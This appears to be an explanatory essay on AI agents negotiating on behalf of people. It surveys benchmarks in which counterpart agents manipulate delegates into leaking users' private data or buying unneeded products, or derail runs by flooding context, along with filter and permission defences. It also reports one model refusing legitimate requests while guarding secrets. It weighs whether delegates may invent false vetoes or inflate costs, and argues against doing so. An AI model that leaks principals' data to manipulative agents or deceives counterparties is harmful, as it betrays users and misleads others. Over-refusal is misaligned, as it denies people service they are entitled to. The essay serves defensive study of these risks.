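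Claude took context into account, but not enough. Attacks seeking health data succeeded 96% of the time in insurance, where such questions are normal, and 50% of the time in real estate. Even attacks seeking information unrelated to the task succeeded 58% of the time in insurance and 72% of the time in real estate.

Gomaa and colleagues also conclude that more capable models leak more. This may be partly because weaker assistants get less done and so have fewer chances to leak. In travel planning, Claude Haiku 3.5 completed only 65% of the required parts of a plan and leaked in 33% of attacks. But completing more of a plan doesn't always mean leaking more. Grok 3 completed 99% and leaked in 68% of attacks, while GPT-5 completed 97% and leaked in 89%. All of these models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

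### Lost secrets and unchanged scores

A successful attack may not be visible in the group's results. In *Terrarium*, an agent running GPT-4.1-mini was explicitly instructed not to reveal private information about others. It received such information from one agent, and another agent then extracted it in conversation with 100% accuracy.

Sabotage had much less effect. One adversarial agent among ten lowered the group's scheduling score from 81.8 to 81.7 out of 100. An outsider who inserted false messages lowered it by 1.0 point with one attempt and 2.7 with three. Scores varied by 5 to 10 points between runs, so even the largest drop could be chance. *Terrarium* states that a single adversarial agent can misalign the whole system, but these figures don't support that.

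Another attack succeeded every time by flooding the agents with text until they had no room left to process the conversation, which made the run fail. That failure would be obvious to the principals, but a stolen secret would not, because a group can still schedule all its meetings successfully after one member's agent has told everyone about a medical appointment.

### When leaks spread

In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) placed 2,533 agents with no shared task on a simulated discussion site for 25 days. Each agent had a detailed profile of an invented human user. The agents wrote about 111,000 posts and replies, of which roughly 2,500 leaked information about the agents' users.

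A reply leaked 12.8% of the time if the previous one had leaked, and 1.6% of the time if it had not. Priyanshu and colleagues attribute this eightfold difference to social contagion, meaning that agents share more after others have done so. The topic could also explain some of the difference. Leakage ranged from under 2% in technical communities to over 16% in a community for introductions, where every message is more likely to contain personal details. Separating the two explanations would require comparing replies within the same community or inserting a leak into some threads at random.

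In either case, a delegate risks revealing private information in a group chat where others explain their absences. If Ana's delegate mentions her trade fair and Chloe's mentions a client, Ben's may mention that his own absence has to do with his father.

### Relying on the model's judgement

The simplest defence is to tell the agent to be careful. The table compares leaks with and without such instructions. The figures for the discussion site count messages that contained leaks in a second experiment. In that experiment, single agents read a fixed copy of the site, usually with added posts that encouraged sharing.

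| Test and model | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConVerse travel, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 44% | −35% |
| ConVerse travel, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 17% | −39% |
| Discussion site, GPT-4o | 2,624 | 2,102 | −20% |
| Discussion site, GPT-5 mini | 2,889 | 2,194 | −24% |
| Discussion site, GPT-5 | 2,296 | 482 | −79% |
| AgentSocialBench, two parties, average | 0.36 | 0.32 | −11% |

Privacy instructions reduced task completion only slightly in AgentSocialBench's two-party scenarios, from 81.8% to 79.5% under the fullest version. But how well the instructions work varies greatly between models, and the same model can behave very differently from one test to another. GPT-5 followed the privacy instruction well on the discussion site, yet it had the highest leakage in ConVerse, where it had no such instruction and a counterpart gave it reasons to share. Newer models may have better judgement,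 but a principal would need evidence from conversations like their own before relying on it.

### Giving the agent less to reveal

An agent can't reveal data it never receives, so AirGapAgent, a 2024 design by Bagdasarian and colleagues, uses a language model to check each piece of data for relevance to the task before the agent sees it. The agent then receives each piece in full or not at all.

In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) tested an adapted version against ConVerse's travel attacks, using GPT-5 and two of the four users. Privacy attacks still succeeded 67% of the time. One reason is that relevant data pass through in full detail, so an assistant that needs only the user's approximate location receives the whole address.

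That doesn't explain why even irrelevant information leaked in 65% of the attacks that sought it. The check apparently let much of it through. Travel planning covers restaurants, activities and insurance, and one email can contain both a useful date and a private remark. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of selecting data than against limiting data in general. Selecting data for a single meeting is much easier, because Ben's delegate needs only his row of costs.

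### Filters between the agents

Abdelnabi and colleagues' design uses two filters. The first reduces the detail in the user's data before they reach the assistant, for example by replacing a home address with "the Paris area". It has no access to the counterpart's messages, so the counterpart can't manipulate it into passing on more detail. A filter on the assistant's outgoing messages would lack this protection, because the counterpart could already have influenced what the assistant wrote.

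The second filter converts incoming messages into a fixed form. If a travel agent offers a hotel with a long sales pitch, it works as follows:

1. A language model picks out the facts that have a field in the form, such as the price per night, the dates and the star rating.
2. An ordinary program checks every field and removes anything with the wrong type or an unlisted value.
3. The program replaces free text, such as the hotel's name, with a label like "hotel_1".

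The assistant never sees the sales pitch. A manipulative message might still fool the language model in the first step, but the program would reject anything that doesn't fit the form.

The next table shows how often ConVerse's travel attacks succeeded against GPT-5 with each filter.

| Filters | Privacy attacks | Security attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Less detail in the user's data | 29.3% | 30.8% |
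| Fixed form for incoming messages | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The fixed form alone protected against privacy attacks better than limiting the data did, because it also removed the counterpart's requests for private details. The difference between 1.1% and 3.3% in the last column is within the margin of error. Across all three domains, the two filters together reduced the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 85% to 10% and that of security attacks from 60% to 3%.

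The filters did not generally make the plans worse. In the travel privacy tests, GPT-5's plans covered 96% of the required parts, compared with 97% without the filters. Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage fell from 91% to 87%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 83% to 96%. Each filter adds one short call to a language model per turn. Someone also has to create the forms and rules for each domain. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model derive them from example conversations with two of the four users in each domain. In travel planning, the forms and rules worked almost as well for the other two users, with 9.1% of privacy attacks on GPT-5 succeeding, compared with 6.4%.

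Some attacks get through because they fit the form. About three quarters of the remaining security failures were offers of real products that the user didn't need. A counterpart can also enter a false price, and Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing the sales talk may remove a warning sign. Most of the privacy failures involved too much detail, such as naming rock climbing and scuba diving instead of using the test's broader term, "high-risk adventure activities".

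A form also excludes helpful ideas that its designers didn't foresee. For the three friends, it might allow only a day and an answer. That would prevent any mention of Ben's father, but it would also block an offer from Ana to meet near Ben's office, which could make Tuesday acceptable to him.

### Can permissions work when agents talk freely?

Most software protects data with fixed permissions. For example, when a user asks an agent for their emails, the program that fetches them searches only that user's account, whatever the agent requests. *MAS-Guard* (2026) extends this idea to groups of agents. For each task, it uses a list of the data fields that agents may share and the routes by which they may share them.

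In one of its tests, the list comes from the scenario's own record of what is allowed. The test therefore measures how well the system enforces a complete list, but not whether anyone could write such a list for a real user's week. It also covers only four of the seven channels that the original benchmark checks for leaks, leaving out shared memory, logs and files.

Hylak objects to relying on fixed permissions because he expects them to produce so many approval requests that users would turn the requests off. He therefore thinks security will have to depend more on the model itself, perhaps with additional safety classifiers.

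The filter results are the best evidence against this view. A fixed form is a kind of permission, since it determines what one agent may tell another, and it stopped far more attacks than cautious instructions did. A narrow permission could cover even the dish soap question, for example by allowing a yes-or-no answer about recent household purchases. But someone would have to think of that permission in advance, which is harder for roommates and relatives, who may ask about almost anything, than for hotels and insurers, whose questions are predictable.

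Hylak would rather have several agents with narrow access than one that can do everything, so that an agent with a person's therapy notes could not message a co-worker at all. This fixed limit holds however persuasive the other party is. It would also have to cover the user's other agents, because AgentSocialBench found the most leakage between agents of the same user. If the therapy agent can talk freely with the agent that writes to co-workers, the notes may still reach co-workers.

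*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) proposes using both approaches. Agents could explain the context of a meeting in ordinary language, while each user's filter checks the messages against agreed norms and blocks threats or pressure. For high-value tasks, the agents would follow a formal contract that sets out who may do what and when. Engineers could check in advance that the contract always lets the task finish and rules out certain harmful steps. The friends' delegates could discuss restaurants freely but buy concert tickets under a contract in which nobody pays until all three have confirmed.

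## What a delegate owes its principal and the other people

Suppose Ben tells his delegate, "Get me out of Tuesday." The quickest way would be to send a false veto, which would probably work unless the friends use payments that reward honesty. Whether the delegate should send one depends on what it owes Ben and what it owes Ana and Chloe. Agency law sets out the duties of lawyers, estate agents and brokers, who also act for one person in dealings with others. Microsoft argues that AI agents should ultimately meet similar standards of care, loyalty and confidentiality.

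The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. A program is not a legal person and can't agree in this sense, so the duties of agency law don't bind it directly. They are still a good starting point for deciding how a delegate should behave.

| Duty | What a human agent must do | What Ben's delegate should do |
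|---|---|---|
| Authority | Stay within what the principal has asked for | Agree to a dinner date, but not offer to pay for everyone |
| Care | Work as competently as such agents normally do | Check the calendar before accepting |
| Loyalty | Put the principal's interests before its own | Suggest a restaurant Ben likes, not one that pays the delegate's maker |
| Confidentiality | Not misuse what it learns about the principal | Refuse Monday without mentioning Ben's father |

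### What each duty requires

An agent has *actual authority* for an act if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. Instructions are rarely complete, so the law adds *implied authority*, which *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes as authority for whatever the agent "reasonably understands" the task to require. Ben's request lets his delegate decline Tuesday and suggest other days. It doesn't clearly let the delegate lie, because the delegate can decline a day without lying.

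*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that agents must show the care that is normal in similar circumstances, and that those with special skills must use them. A delegate that can read a year of calendar entries in seconds therefore has less excuse than a temporary secretary for not noticing that Ben never has meetings on Mondays. Microsoft's scores for outcome and due diligence are an attempt to measure this duty of care, but they don't cover loyalty or confidentiality.

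A duty of loyalty fits AI agents awkwardly, since there is only limited, though growing, evidence that they pursue interests of their own (*Governing AI Agents*, 2025). They can still fail their users, for example by using confidential information for marketing or to train new models. Usually, the competing interest is the company's. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lets the company train its models on users' information unless they opt out. Opting out doesn't cover information flagged for safety review or models already trained. The policy excludes data received directly from Google Workspace from training.

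The company's position is even more awkward if it runs the delegates on both sides. A human agent normally needs informed consent from both principals to represent them in the same deal. Ana, Ben and Chloe may know that they all use Instinct without understanding how the company keeps their interests separate.

An agent's duty of confidentiality covers more than the task at hand. Boise State University's textbook chapter *Duties and Stakeholder Theory* explains that agents may not use confidential information against the principal, even if they came across it by accident. If Ben's delegate learns about Ben's father while searching Ben's email for a flight, the duty still applies. It also continues after the agent stops working for the principal.

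Deleting the data would be the safest way for a delegate to meet that last requirement, but delegates do not always do this. *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)* (Zeeb, 2026) reports that a user, Claire Vo, disconnected Instinct from her Google account at 11 a.m. and received a summary of her inbox at 2 p.m. Her data export contained the full text of messages. Instinct acknowledged the gap and added a deletion tool. Zeeb writes for Vellum, which sells a competing assistant, but Zeeb names the user and credits Instinct with the fix.

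### Three hard cases

Ben's delegate should not invent a veto by claiming that he can't meet on Tuesday. Ben is entitled to refuse that day, and his delegate can honestly write that he doesn't want to meet then. Ana can respond to a refusal by making Tuesday easier for him. Suppose she offers to meet near Ben's office, which lowers Tuesday's inconvenience from 4 to 0 for him and raises it from 2 to 4 for her. The inconvenience for Ana, Ben and Chloe would then be 4, 0 and 1, compared with 5, 1 and 3 on Wednesday. All three would be better off, but Ana has no reason to make the offer if she believes that Ben can't come at all.

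False vetoes also make true ones less credible. If delegates routinely invented vetoes, Ana's delegate would have reason to ask for proof that Ben is busy on Mondays, and he could give it only by revealing why he is busy.

Exaggerated costs are less clear-cut. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to knowingly make false statements of material fact to others, but ordinarily don't treat a statement about what settlement a client would accept as a statement of material fact. Experienced negotiators expect some bluffing about such limits. By this standard, a delegate haggling over a van could claim that Ben would pay at most 50 when he would pay 60. But in a protocol that adds up everyone's costs, the other delegates use the reported number as a measurement, so reporting 7 when the cost is 4 is closer to falsifying a bill than to bluffing. Delegates that declined to reveal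 their limits, and never bluffed, would be simpler and safer for the principal's reputation.

**May a delegate keep quiet about how weak a preference is?** Suppose Tuesday's inconvenience to Ben is only 2 and Wednesday's is still 1. His delegate writes, "Ben would prefer Wednesday." If the others agree to Wednesday out of kindness, Ben gains 1, while Ana loses 3 and Chloe loses 2. Ben's delegate has not lied, and human agents generally have no duty to volunteer their principal's weak points. But if Ana's delegate asks how much Ben minds Tuesday, Ben's delegate should answer truthfully or decline to answer, and should not call Tuesday "really difficult".

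Ben's delegate may refuse to say why Monday is impossible, and it should refuse unless Ben has allowed it to explain. The others need to know that the veto is real, but not the reason for it. If Ben has confirmed the veto himself, the delegate can say so. It may not invent a reason, such as a client meeting.

Luba Yudasina's planned surprise is a harder case because her boyfriend's agent would have to keep a secret from its own principal. He might want to be surprised, but his agent can't tell that from her message, so it should follow a general instruction from him, such as to keep birthday plans secret as long as they don't spend his money. Without such an instruction, the agent should be honest and warn Yudasina's agent that it may tell him.

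### Honesty toward people who are not the principal

Some developers address this in their published rules for model behavior. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that in a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party but not represent that party's interests. Claude should also treat instructions from people or agents that are not its principals as information rather than orders. Under these rules, Ben's delegate could decline Tuesday and keep his reasons private, but it could not invent a veto. The rules describe what Anthropic intends, and the earlier tests show that models don't always behave as instructed.

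Since August 2, 2026, European law has required AI systems that deal directly with people to disclose at the start that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Constantin (2026), in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants*, notes that the duty also applies to providers outside the EU and protects whoever answers the phone, not just the customer. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

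When Ben's delegate calls a restaurant, the person who answers should therefore learn that they are talking to a machine. The rule doesn't require the delegate to disclose its instructions or how much Ben would pay. It also concerns interactions with people, so it adds little when two delegates exchange messages that no person reads.

### How hard to press

Honesty still leaves a delegate a lot of freedom. One view is that it should use this freedom entirely for its principal, because Ana and Chloe have delegates of their own and Ben's delegate has no authority to give away what belongs to him. A delegate that quietly sacrificed Ben's interests for the group would be disloyal, even if the group's total improved. Delegates that follow this view are also easier to check, because Ben can compare what he got with what was available.

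The opposing view is that the delegate should seek a fair division, because Ben has to live with the others afterwards. Microsoft's own test treats all counterparties alike, but the company accepts that compromise is sometimes right.

Fairness needs a definition, though. If friends meet every week and Tuesdays are harder for Ben than for the others, they could meet on Wednesday every third week to relieve him.

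| Average weekly cost | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Tuesday | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Two Tuesdays, then a Wednesday | 3 | 3 | 1.67 | 7.67 |
| Always Wednesday | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The rotation divides the burden equally between Ana and Ben but adds 0.67 a week to the total. Someone who cares only about the total would reject it, but Ben might reasonably insist on it. A fair-minded delegate would also need a limit on its concessions, because a counterpart that presses harder could otherwise take advantage of it. The delegate could offer the rotation and refuse anything worse for Ben.

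Much of this disagreement disappears once the principal has expressed a wish. If Ben wants to be fair to his friends, a loyal delegate seeks a fair result, and pressing for every advantage would exceed its authority. The two views differ only about what to do when he has given no instruction. The best default probably depends on the counterpart, since few people would want their delegate to be generous to a car dealer or to haggle with a grandmother over who hosts lunch.

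### One agent for everyone

The friends could also do without partisan delegates and let a single agent serve all three. It would not have to persuade anyone to reveal a cost, and differences in bargaining skill would no longer matter. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested how well language models do this job. They describe it as choosing the action that maximises

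Σ *wᵢUᵢ*

where *Uᵢ* is how well the action serves person *i* and *wᵢ* is how much that person counts. The agent must also obey fixed rules about whose instructions take priority and who may see what.

In the scheduling test, one agent had to ask several simulated people when they were free and find a time that suited every required attendee. In a separate test, it had to protect confidential information, such as a salary database, while answering requests from people entitled to see it. The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the 26 models.

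| Model | Meetings arranged | Secrets protected | Legitimate requests served |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 80.1 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.1 | 97.6 | 74.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.4 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.5 | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

Even the best of these models failed to arrange a fifth of the meetings. GPT-5.6 Sol protected almost every secret, but partly by turning away people who had a right to the information. Protection also weakened during long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

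Yang and colleagues then gave four older models the same meetings, but had a single organiser with all the participants' calendars answer for everyone. The success rate rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. For GPT-5.2, it went from 63% to 94% when the participants' constraints were available from the start. The models could therefore often find a suitable time, and much of their difficulty was keeping track of several people at once. But the friends could only use this solution by giving all three calendars to one person.

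The absolute scores depend on the simulated participants. When Yang and colleagues had a weaker model play them, success fell by 3 to 28 points. They did not compare a shared agent with separate delegates on the same meetings, so the results don't show which arrangement works better. The best models of late 2026 are newer than the ones tested and may lose track of people less often.

Even with a better model, someone would still need to decide how much each person's preferences count. If Ben's counted twice as much as the others', the meeting would move to Wednesday. Yang and colleagues set the priorities in advance, using ranks from intern to chief executive in one test and equal weights for the meetings. Models' outputs may also reflect assumptions about whose wishes matter. When the most junior job title held the highest authority, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions correctly 6.7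 points less often, while the other three models tested showed no clear change.

A shared agent seems best suited to groups, such as firms or families, that already have an accepted way to settle these questions. It also suits tasks in which people's interests mostly align. Ben would have more reason to want his own delegate when selling his van to Chloe than when choosing a restaurant with her.

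### When a "yes" binds the principal

If Ben's delegate agrees to dinner on Tuesday and Ben doesn't come, his friends may be annoyed, but they can't sue him, because social plans are normally not contracts. If the delegate agrees to concert tickets or van hire, however, it may commit Ben to paying.

This can happen through actual authority or through *apparent authority*, which exists when the other side reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for the principal. Suppose Ben tells a van company that his assistant handles his bookings, but privately tells the assistant not to pay more than 50. If the assistant agrees to 60, Ben may have to pay, because the company had no way to know about the limit. The assistant's own claim to represent Ben would not be enough, because the company's belief has to come from his words or conduct.

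The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly all US states have adopted, also allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the resulting terms". *Delegating to Machines The Legal Fine Print*, a set of legal slides, lists two conditions: both parties must have agreed to deal electronically, and a person who makes an error must be able to escape the contract if they had no chance to prevent the error. The second condition works well for a mistyped quantity, but less well when the delegate itself misjudges what its principal wants.

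It can also be hard to say when the principal agreed. Mondaq's *Contracting by agent when the agent clicks who assents* points out that assent may be spread across settings, permissions and the agent's actions. Ben might have ticked a box in June, set a spending limit in August and never seen the offer his delegate accepted in October.

Companies are settling part of the question in their terms of service. According to Zeeb, Instinct's terms appoint the service as the user's agent, authorise it to enter into binding agreements and make the user responsible for the consequences. The American retailer Target similarly treats its shopping assistant's orders as authorised by the customer, but doesn't guarantee that the assistant will always act as the customer intends, according to Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026).

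These terms reverse part of the usual arrangement, in which a human agent who stays within their authority can pass the costs on to the principal, but one who exceeds it becomes liable. Software can't pay damages, so someone else has to bear the loss from its unauthorised acts, and under terms like these it is the user, who had the least control over how the agent works. Better records don't solve this. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, observes that Google's tracking doesn't help a user whose agent has bought something without approval.

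A delegate can avoid many of these disputes by making clear whether a message is tentative or a commitment. If it writes "Tuesday looks possible, but Ben still has to confirm," no one has reason to believe that Ben has agreed.

### Proving whom an agent represents

Before Ana's delegate relies on an answer from Ben's, it needs proof that the other agent works for Ben, that he has authorised it to make this kind of commitment, and that he has not since withdrawn that authority. A phone number or an introduction proves none of this. On Instinct's network, the company can vouch for both agents, but when the agents belong to different companies, the message has to include the proof.

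One solution is a digitally signed mandate. Ben's device signs a statement that a particular agent may buy concert tickets for him until Friday. Anyone with Ben's public key can check the signature, and a public list shows whether he has cancelled the mandate. But the mandate should not reveal too much. If it allowed the agent to spend "up to 60", the seller could see that limit and push the price up to it. Ben's device could instead sign a separate approval for the final price.

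Such a mandate proves only who authorised the agent, not that a veto is genuine or that the agent has understood Ben correctly.

Who can enforce these checks depends on who governs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government in August, distinguish three situations:

- One organisation governs all the agents and can change any of them.
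- Several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules.
- Agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

The framework is written for organisations and does not directly analyse dealings between consumers' agents, but the three friends could be in any of these situations. If they all use Instinct, one company can require identity checks and shut down a misbehaving delegate. If they use different products under a shared standard, the companies have to agree on the checks. If their agents simply email each other, each delegate has to decide for itself whom to trust. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

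The friends can have different interests even when one organisation governs all their delegates. Instinct could stop Ben's delegate from impersonating Chloe's, but it would still have to decide whether to let Ben's delegate push for Wednesday.

### Agreeing on instructions beforehand

The principals can reduce some conflicts before their delegates start. Suppose Ana and Ben worry that their delegates will both hold out until the deadline and leave the friends with no meeting, at a cost of 6 each. They could agree with Chloe to have a video call in that case, at a cost of 3 each.

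| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Wednesday | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| No meeting | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Video call | 3 | 3 | 3 |

But the milder fallback could change how the delegates bargain. Ana's delegate would now rather have the call than accept Wednesday, and Ben's would rather have it than accept Tuesday. Both would hold out, so the friends would always end up with the call. If they would otherwise have agreed on Tuesday, Ana and Chloe would be worse off.

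In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described a way around this problem. The principals tell their delegates to bargain exactly as if a deadlock still meant no meeting. The delegates then reach the same agreements as before and deadlock just as often, but each deadlock now leads to a call. No one can be worse off, and everyone is better off whenever a deadlock occurs. They call this a *safe Pareto improvement*, "safe" because the principals don't have to predict how the delegates will bargain or agree on what would be fair.

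The guarantee depends on the delegates treating the two situations alike. If Ben secretly told his delegate about the call, it could hold out at little risk while Ana's delegate still expected a deadlock to bring a loss of 6. So the friends would need a way to check one another's instructions. They would also have to choose their delegates' bargaining styles before agreeing on the call, because each of them has a reason to pick a more stubborn delegate once a deadlock does less harm.
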